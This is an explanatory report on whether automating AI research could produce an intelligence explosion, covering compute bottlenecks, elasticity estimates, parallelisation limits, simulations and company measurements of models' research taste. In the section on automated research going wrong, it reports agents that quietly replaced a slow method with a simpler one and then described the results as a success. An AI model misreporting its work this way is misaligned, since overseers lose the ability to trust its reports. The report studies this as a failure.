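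Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to set out the case that experiments will hold AI research back, then gives reasons to doubt it. Estimates of the elasticity from other parts of the economy put the ceiling at between 2 and 100 times the current pace. But these estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Over longer periods the measured elasticity tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have.

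The formula also assumes a single route to progress that needs both labour and experiments. The research note suggests that an AI company may have several independent routes to better software, such as learning from much smaller experiments or building better tools around a finished model, and may need only one of them to work. The number of experiments can also grow, since more efficient algorithms can reduce the compute each one needs. The ceiling of 5 is a result of assuming that E is fixed and σ stays at 0.7, rather than a finding about AI research.

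A different formula can remove the ceiling. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They describe each stage as a possible bottleneck, but they multiply the four stages' productivities together, so a tenfold gain at the idea stage makes science ten times as productive however slow the testing is. If the elasticity of substitution between stages were below 1, slow testing would limit the gain. They also assume that human judgement will be indispensable where data are sparse for roughly the next ten years.

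Practical skill can relieve a shortage of experiments. The visitor from Moscow who halved the Glasgow group's pumping time let them run more trials with the same equipment, effectively raising E. A researcher who can predict which trials will be uninformative can learn more from the same number of trials. An AI without these skills would run short of experiments sooner than its owners expected, and acquiring them would postpone the shortage.

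### Telling a delay from a stop

Jones's equation implies that once research effort reaches a ceiling, efficiency keeps rising but ever more slowly, because ideas keep getting harder to find and effort no longer grows to compensate. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

The table compares this with lighter burdens. In the unburdened case, the first doubling of efficiency takes 8 months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The equation gives roughly this ratio when λ is 1 and β is 0.5.

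| Months needed for: | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | All doublings, without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burden | 8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 26 | 27 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 12 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 39 | 40 |
| Every step takes 4 months longer | 12 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 66 | no limit |
| Research effort cannot grow | 8 | 32 | 181 | 599 | no limit |

If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the whole process takes about 40 months instead of 27, but each doubling is still faster than the last. Unwritten knowledge would have this effect if AI researchers had to spend a fixed share of their time relearning what people already knew.

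If every doubling takes an extra four months, perhaps for a training run that nobody can shorten, the first is equally slow. But later doublings still take more than four months each, so growth settles into a steady exponential rate. If research effort cannot grow at all, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth never accelerates. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take about 50 years.

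Ord examines the fixed delay in more detail, using "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Efficiency can become infinite at a finite date, called a singularity, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If three successive four-month rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, 4 and 16, efficiency would rise 128-fold in a year. The third row of the table shows a steady rate only because each round brings exactly one doubling.

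No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one to. If a model reaches a singularity on some date, a limit missing from the model must take effect by then. The importance of that limit depends on how far AI has improved by that point, because a limit that applies only after a millionfold gain constrains AI far less than one that applies after a fivefold gain.

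### When AI research accelerates and the economy does not

So far, the models of AI research have measured progress with a single number, as if an AI that improved at research improved equally at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider uneven progress. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research.

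Whether AI research accelerates therefore does not depend on broad capabilities. An AI could be mediocre at accounting, nursing and sales and still improve its own algorithms faster and faster. Whether economic growth also accelerates depends on how much each further gain in algorithms adds to broad capabilities, and on whether that amount shrinks as the algorithms improve.

AI research can accelerate while the growth of broad capabilities slows. Suppose each one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of further discoveries by 1.3 per cent. The growth rate of efficiency is then 23 per cent higher after each doubling of efficiency. Suppose also that each one per cent gain weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.4 per cent, which makes that effect 24 per cent weaker after each doubling. The growth rate of broad capabilities is the growth rate of efficiency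 multiplied by this effect, so it falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if broad skills need data that better algorithms cannot supply. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can easily check the result, as in software, games and mathematics. Tacit knowledge can be divided the same way. An AI doesn't need to know what an office manager knows about her suppliers to improve a training algorithm, so lacking that knowledge would hold back only its broad capabilities. An AI researcher's unwritten judgement is one of the narrow skills used to improve algorithms, so a shortage of it would weaken the feedback loop.

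The sharp division between narrow and broad is an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues call a strong simplification. They say it could fail if an AI working only on narrow research goals discovered algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning after release. Broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.

A similar division can exist within AI research. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's use to zero, the system still needs half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that ends when the unimproved process accounts for most of the computing power used. They think AI will probably help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster.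 It may help less with the model's basic design, where a test takes far more.

### Feedback between sectors

AI research also depends on chips, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, and progress there could make up for diminishing returns to software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors. Discoveries in one sector can speed up research in another, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

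Sectors that would each slow down on their own can accelerate together if they speed up each other's research. Suppose a one per cent improvement in software speeds up further software research by 0.8 per cent, and the same is true of chips and chip research. Either sector alone would slow down. But if each improvement also speeds up research in the other sector by 0.3 per cent, then a one per cent improvement in both technologies makes research in each 1.1 per cent faster, and both sectors accelerate.

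For a larger network, Davidson and colleagues put all such effects into a table (a matrix) and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth. As in the simpler models, growth accelerates if this number is above 1. In the two-sector example it is 1.1. If better software speeds up chip research by 0.1 per cent instead of 0.3, the number falls to 0.97 and growth no longer accelerates, even though software research itself has not changed.

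Tacit knowledge could weaken this kind of link. If engineers in a chip factory rely on skills that no AI has learned, better software will do less to increase chip production. The link might strengthen later as AI systems gain experience in the factory, in which case tacit knowledge would only delay the acceleration. The loop through money may also not require AI to transform the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that it can run through a single AI company, which earns more from a better model and spends the revenue on more chips.

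Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of research tasks in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti would agree with much of this, since growth in their model also explodes once machines have taken over the last essential tasks. They get decades instead of years largely because they base the speed of automation on past rates, including those in the computer industry, whereas Davidson and colleagues begin with software research already automated. Neither simulation includes a separate estimate of how long AI would take to learn unwritten skills or how many trials it would need. That learning time is part of the assumed pace of automation,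 and changing that pace can turn six years into several decades.

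## AI laboratories: does research on AI need ever more computing power?

An AI company runs most of its experiments on computers. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually trains one small model with it and one without, then compares the results. If the method helps, she repeats the test at larger sizes before the company risks a full training run on it. Each trial takes up chips that another trial could have used. How much a few million AIs doing research could speed up this work therefore depends on how many experiments they would need and how large those would have to be.

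Companies already use far more computing power to find out what works than to train the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

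The OpenAI figure comes from documents that the company showed to investors before the year ended. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the estimate, also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Even so, final runs would have had to cost about five times the estimate to make up half of the total.

So far, AI companies have done research with a growing stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth, so the past is a poor guide to it.

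### Improvements that appear only at scale

Small experiments take little computing power, and AI researchers could run huge numbers of them. These would be enough to improve large models if every method that helped a small model helped a large one by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gains from the most important methods of the past decade differed between small and large models.

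Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and removed the innovations of that period, separately and together. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

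Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the ratio would be 352 for an early transformer at the scale of computing power used for notable models in 2023.

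The other change corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. They had misjudged the balance, partly because the models they tested were small. Within the range they tested, their rule works about as well as the "Chinchilla" rule that replaced it in 2022, but the gap widens as models grow. At the scale of training reached by 2023, the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much computing power for the same performance.

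Together the two changes account for about a 1,300-fold gain, out of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, or 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale. The exact multiples are uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 2023 computing budgets were many thousands of times larger than those tested. The study also stops before the recent advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

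If the next advance resembles the transformer, AI researchers confined to small experiments might discard it because the gain looked modest, or because it did worse than existing methods at that size. They might also find it but lack the computing power to use it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of training the company can afford. Once the company's algorithms can use more chips than it has, further discoveries add nothing until it gets more.

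They also suggest a more hopeful reading, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because growing budgets made those methods worth finding. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

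Whether abundant AI labour could make up for scarce experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is added. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity directly for AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental costs and training compute.

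The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power will buy so much more of it that computing takes a larger share of the budget. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy only a little more, and computing's share will fall.

Over the decade, calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and its share of spending rose. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could replace computing power fairly easily and there would be no ceiling. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of calculations, they found that companies had spent a rising share on experiments as their relative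 price rose, which gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ in what they count as an experiment. If a useful experiment can stay the same size while models grow, cheaper chips and better algorithms both allow more experiments. If it has to grow with the largest models, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because they make the full-sized model and the test of it more efficient in the same proportion. Researchers could avoid this limit by getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones, but Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant.

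Neither estimate is solid. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the results, but if it changed, the error could distort both estimates. It would distort the near-frontier estimate most, because that estimate in effect depends on the assumption that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The other estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

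### How low could the ceiling be?

In a blog post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, an explosion driven by software alone could last only until computing power became the bottleneck. How soon that happens depends on how strongly they complement each other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but noted that such complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and wrote that at that value the explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

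Forethought replies that an elasticity of 0.7 would cap software progress at five or six times today's pace even with unlimited superintelligent researchers, which it finds implausible. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run more of them at small scale and tune every part of the system. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer opportunities of this kind. Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress at least 30 times faster than today's.

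It also gives a historical argument against the idea that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to their size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This counts heavily against the estimate near zero. But the same decade also brought many more researchers and far more computing power for smaller experiments. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from the larger training runs.

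Despite these replies, Forethought gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective computing power (the chips' computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year, so its disagreement with Epoch AI may be smaller than it looks.

Wages, staff numbers, chip purchases and model sizes all rose together, so more data of the same kind would not settle the question. An experiment could separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Only a company that can afford near-frontier experiments could test whether such experiments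 are indispensable.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose an elasticity by asking how much research effort rises when the available AI improves. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their account, progress accelerates without extra chips or people if the product of three numbers is above 1:

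return to research × index points gained from better algorithms × extra research effort per index point

They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the computing power available for experiments. They use 6.5 for the next term, because the index has risen by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grew 2.72-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The last term therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each index point has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

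Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Unless that gain triples research effort, the next tripling of efficiency will take longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to a strong enough feedback loop by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, so the feedback loop would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

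The evidence for each of these inputs is weak. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the threshold depends on which one is used. The table keeps the other inputs the same, including the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
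| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value used) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold (the highest estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

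The 9 per cent average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a speed-up in people's own tasks overstates the gain in research effort, because research also needs experiments. A twofold uplift would give only 4 per cent a point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If uplift had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been increasing.

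### Dividing research among a million agents

The calculations so far assume that a company can put any number of AI researchers to work at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that they can't all be useful. A factory that doubles its inputs can at least make twice as many robots, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers gains nothing if the added researchers have the same ideas as the others.

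Standard growth models include a penalty for duplication, but they still allow progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell thinks the speed of progress has a maximum at any given time. Some computations in a training run can't start until others have finished, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelisation technology". An example is Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

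In his model, the effective amount of research is limited by the number of researchers or by parallelisation technology, which coordinates their work, whichever is scarcer. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion happens as in the standard models. If coordination improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

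AIs doing research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every record of their work. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future training methods might give AI teams more varied ways of thinking than human teams have.

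There is little evidence on where the maximum lies. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a related result on the NanoGPT task from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas human contributors kept finding more. The agents' curve came from a single run, so it shows how far one attempt gets with more money rather than what a well-organised team could do.

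The time a company takes to turn a discovery into a better model sets another limit. In Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), an improvement in AI speeds up research only after it has been tested and trained into a successor. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It measures how much further improvement each gain leads to in the next development cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. Gains compound if the number is above 1.

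In this model, more researchers and chips speed up progress, but a gain still can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise that limit to about fivefold. A company can shorten the cycle if it can improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

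### A simulation of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate how fast an explosion might go on a fixed stock of chips if none of these limits stopped it early. They begin with an AI system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour increases 900-fold. They run the model many times, each time drawing three main quantities at random from wide ranges.

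The first is the initial speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. This speed-up is far below 900 times because the number of experiments doesn't grow. They based the range on surveys of AI researchers, estimates of particular savings and a simple economic model. The second is the return to research, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit, which they put at 6 to 16 more factors of ten.

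One estimate gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. Progress at thirty times the recent pace would need a major change in how AI works.

Much of this comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to additional computing power. A year of software progress at eight times its usual pace would therefore equal four years of overall progress, even without any acceleration. With their median values, each of the first few doublings of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. They assume that returns fall as software approaches its limit, so acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to that limit.

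The median return to research, 1.2, depends on several judgements about computing power. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate for image-recognition software. They raise it to 4 because better algorithms also make AI more capable and because companies can improve models after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware. The last reduction, to 1.2, allows for diminishing returns over time. A slightly larger discount for computing power would put the median below 1, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

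The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on the two, 900 times the labour would raise research effort only about 4.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### What AI companies reported in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI did much of the daily work at the leading companies. In October Google released a new model, Argon, along with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon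 scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google's leaders described the same period differently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026) that co-founder Sergey Brin had said AI development inside the company was accelerating and that models were now helping to build their successors. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

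These statements conflict less than they seem to. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of useful research while progress only keeps its old pace. Kavukcuoglu also spoke some weeks after the October report, and AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime. But company leaders have an interest in presenting their products as self-improving, and neither he nor Brin gave a measurement to compare with the steady index. The October finding therefore deserves more weight for the period it covers.

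Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did rise faster than before. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend, in which the best score rose by about 14 points a year. A few high scores can't show whether the feedback loop has crossed the threshold, because companies were buying more chips at the same time. In Burtsev's model, heavy spending can produce rapid progress even when the reproduction number is below 1, and a number just above 1 can at first look like ordinary growth. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to measure, over several development cycles, how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the next improvement has become.

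## AI laboratories: can models learn research taste?

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still speed up its research by choosing better experiments. That takes research taste, the skill of deciding which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust. AI researchers develop it over years of watching ideas fail, and they write down little of it.

Part of research taste is judging whether a method will still help at larger scale. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the model, whereas some other methods help small models but not large ones. Experienced researchers often have a hunch about which kind they are looking at. They also learn to guess why a training run has gone wrong, and when to distrust a good result, for instance because nobody tuned the older method in the comparison.

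The published record is a poor guide to research taste, partly because it leaves out the dead ends. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, point out that a reference list shows which papers researchers found useful, but that knowing which ones to ignore may be the more important skill.

### Why a laboratory can teach this skill

The laser builders had to get their missing knowledge from rivals, but an AI company already employs the people who have the knowledge it needs. They do almost all their work on computers the company controls, so the company can keep the logs of every failed run and the messages in which somebody decided to try it. Researchers who work with AI agents also have to type out what they want done next, which leaves a written record of decisions they used to make silently.

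The company can also check the decisions. It can let a model choose a series of small experiments, measure how much they improve a small network, and reward the choices that worked. A hospital training a model on its doctors' judgement would have to wait to see whether the patients got better or worse.

Checking matters because experts' opinions alone are a noisy signal to learn from. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model. Working individually, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when they discussed their disagreements in pairs and kept only the ratings they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

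Models learn better from experimental results than from opinions, but only where results are plentiful. A company can run thousands of small experiments for a model to learn from, but very few full-sized training runs. It should therefore be easier to train a model to run small experiments well than to train it to predict what will still work at a larger scale. Records of past experiments also lose some of their value whenever the methods change.

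### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from inside a company. It covers work that needs very different amounts of judgement.

The test that requires the least judgement is an optimisation task that Anthropic gives every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code had, so the result doesn't show how much faster a real training run could become. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same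 code.

A second project let the AI choose the experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

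However, two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. People also picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, which gave the agents a number to improve. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, the kind of failure an experienced researcher is supposed to predict.

Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly with records of its researchers' work. In sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the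 best model of November 2025, were rated better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 per cent.

These figures don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a bad move. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If research consisted entirely of these two kinds of moment, about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be bad for Mythos Preview to win half of all comparisons. This calculation is crude, because most decisions are probably neither very good nor very bad, and a suggestion that only equalled the human's presumably didn't count as a win.

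The judge also knew the result of the human's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was judged on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is unproductive.

The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is weaker evidence. It was the median answer in a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even if the gain was fourfold, the researchers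 could still have been making every important decision themselves.

One incident in Anthropic's account shows that a model can sometimes manage without unwritten knowledge. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A veteran engineer might have suspected the flag at once, but Claude could test settings so quickly that it didn't need that intuition.

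### Where automated research went wrong

By contrast, Trehan and Chopra gave their system as little help as they could in a 2025 experiment. They connected six AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to cover the stages from finding an idea to outlining a paper, and used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the experiments. Four machine learning ideas reached implementation, and three of them failed. The fourth became a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards fails. A conference for AI-written research accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions.

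Several of the failures showed poor research taste. In one project, the agents tested their hypothesis against a standard method that was performing 95 per cent below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless. In another, they planned to train on a fixed set of data with a method that has to gather new data as it learns. They also ran an experiment from only one random starting point, despite instructions to pay attention to statistics. When a training job took a long time, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the new method with a simpler, more familiar one. The reports then described the results as a success.

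Little of what the agents missed here was secret. Textbooks tell students to repeat an experiment with different random seeds and to check the baseline first. The agents resembled Polanyi's medical student, who has the list of symptoms but has not learned to apply it to a patient. If that comparison is right, the agents needed practice more than extra documents, and an AI company can give its models practice.

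The experiment covered only four ideas, without repeated trials, and used models that are now more than a year old. Trehan and Chopra also identified the failures by reading the output rather than by counting errors, so their work does not establish how common each kind of failure was.

Researchers in one interview study expected judgement to be the last part of their work that AI would take over. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would first make programmers faster, then take over parts of a research project while people kept control of its direction, and finally run whole projects alone. One professor predicted that by then "the human will become the bottleneck"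 and companies would do all they could to remove people from the process.

They agreed much less about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know the work best but whose careers, and often shareholdings, depend on it. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some were invited because they had published on self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

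### Better at experiments than at ideas

By autumn 2026, models had caught up with experts at one part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming, the model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time.

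Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. The main measure is the chip time needed to reach a given score. If the expert uses 20 hours of chip time and the model uses 10, the model gets a taste rating of 2, or twice the expert's. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a rating of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

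The best score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, they found no acceleration, only a steady doubling every 14.6 months. The number of experiments models needed to reach a good answer was falling much faster than the quality of their final answers was rising. Both trends can be real if each further improvement takes many more experiments than the last.

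Every TasteVal task specifies the problem, gives quick feedback and runs on one chip. A model could therefore score very well and still be unable to judge which problems a laboratory should work on, or which of its own discoveries would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

Models have done less well on tests of those earlier decisions. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of safety proposals on which human researchers mostly agreed, and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. They estimate that a human would match the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way.

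*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approach. Matching is an imperfect test, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. But when experts rated the work without knowing who had written it, they gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that matched no human paper, so few of those ideas can have been brilliant ones that researchers overlooked.

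Models' ideas also resemble one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the earlier papers that human researchers had built on and found that the models' ideas covered a much narrower range than the humans'. This supports Trammell's worry that a million copies of one model might be worth far fewer than a million researchers.

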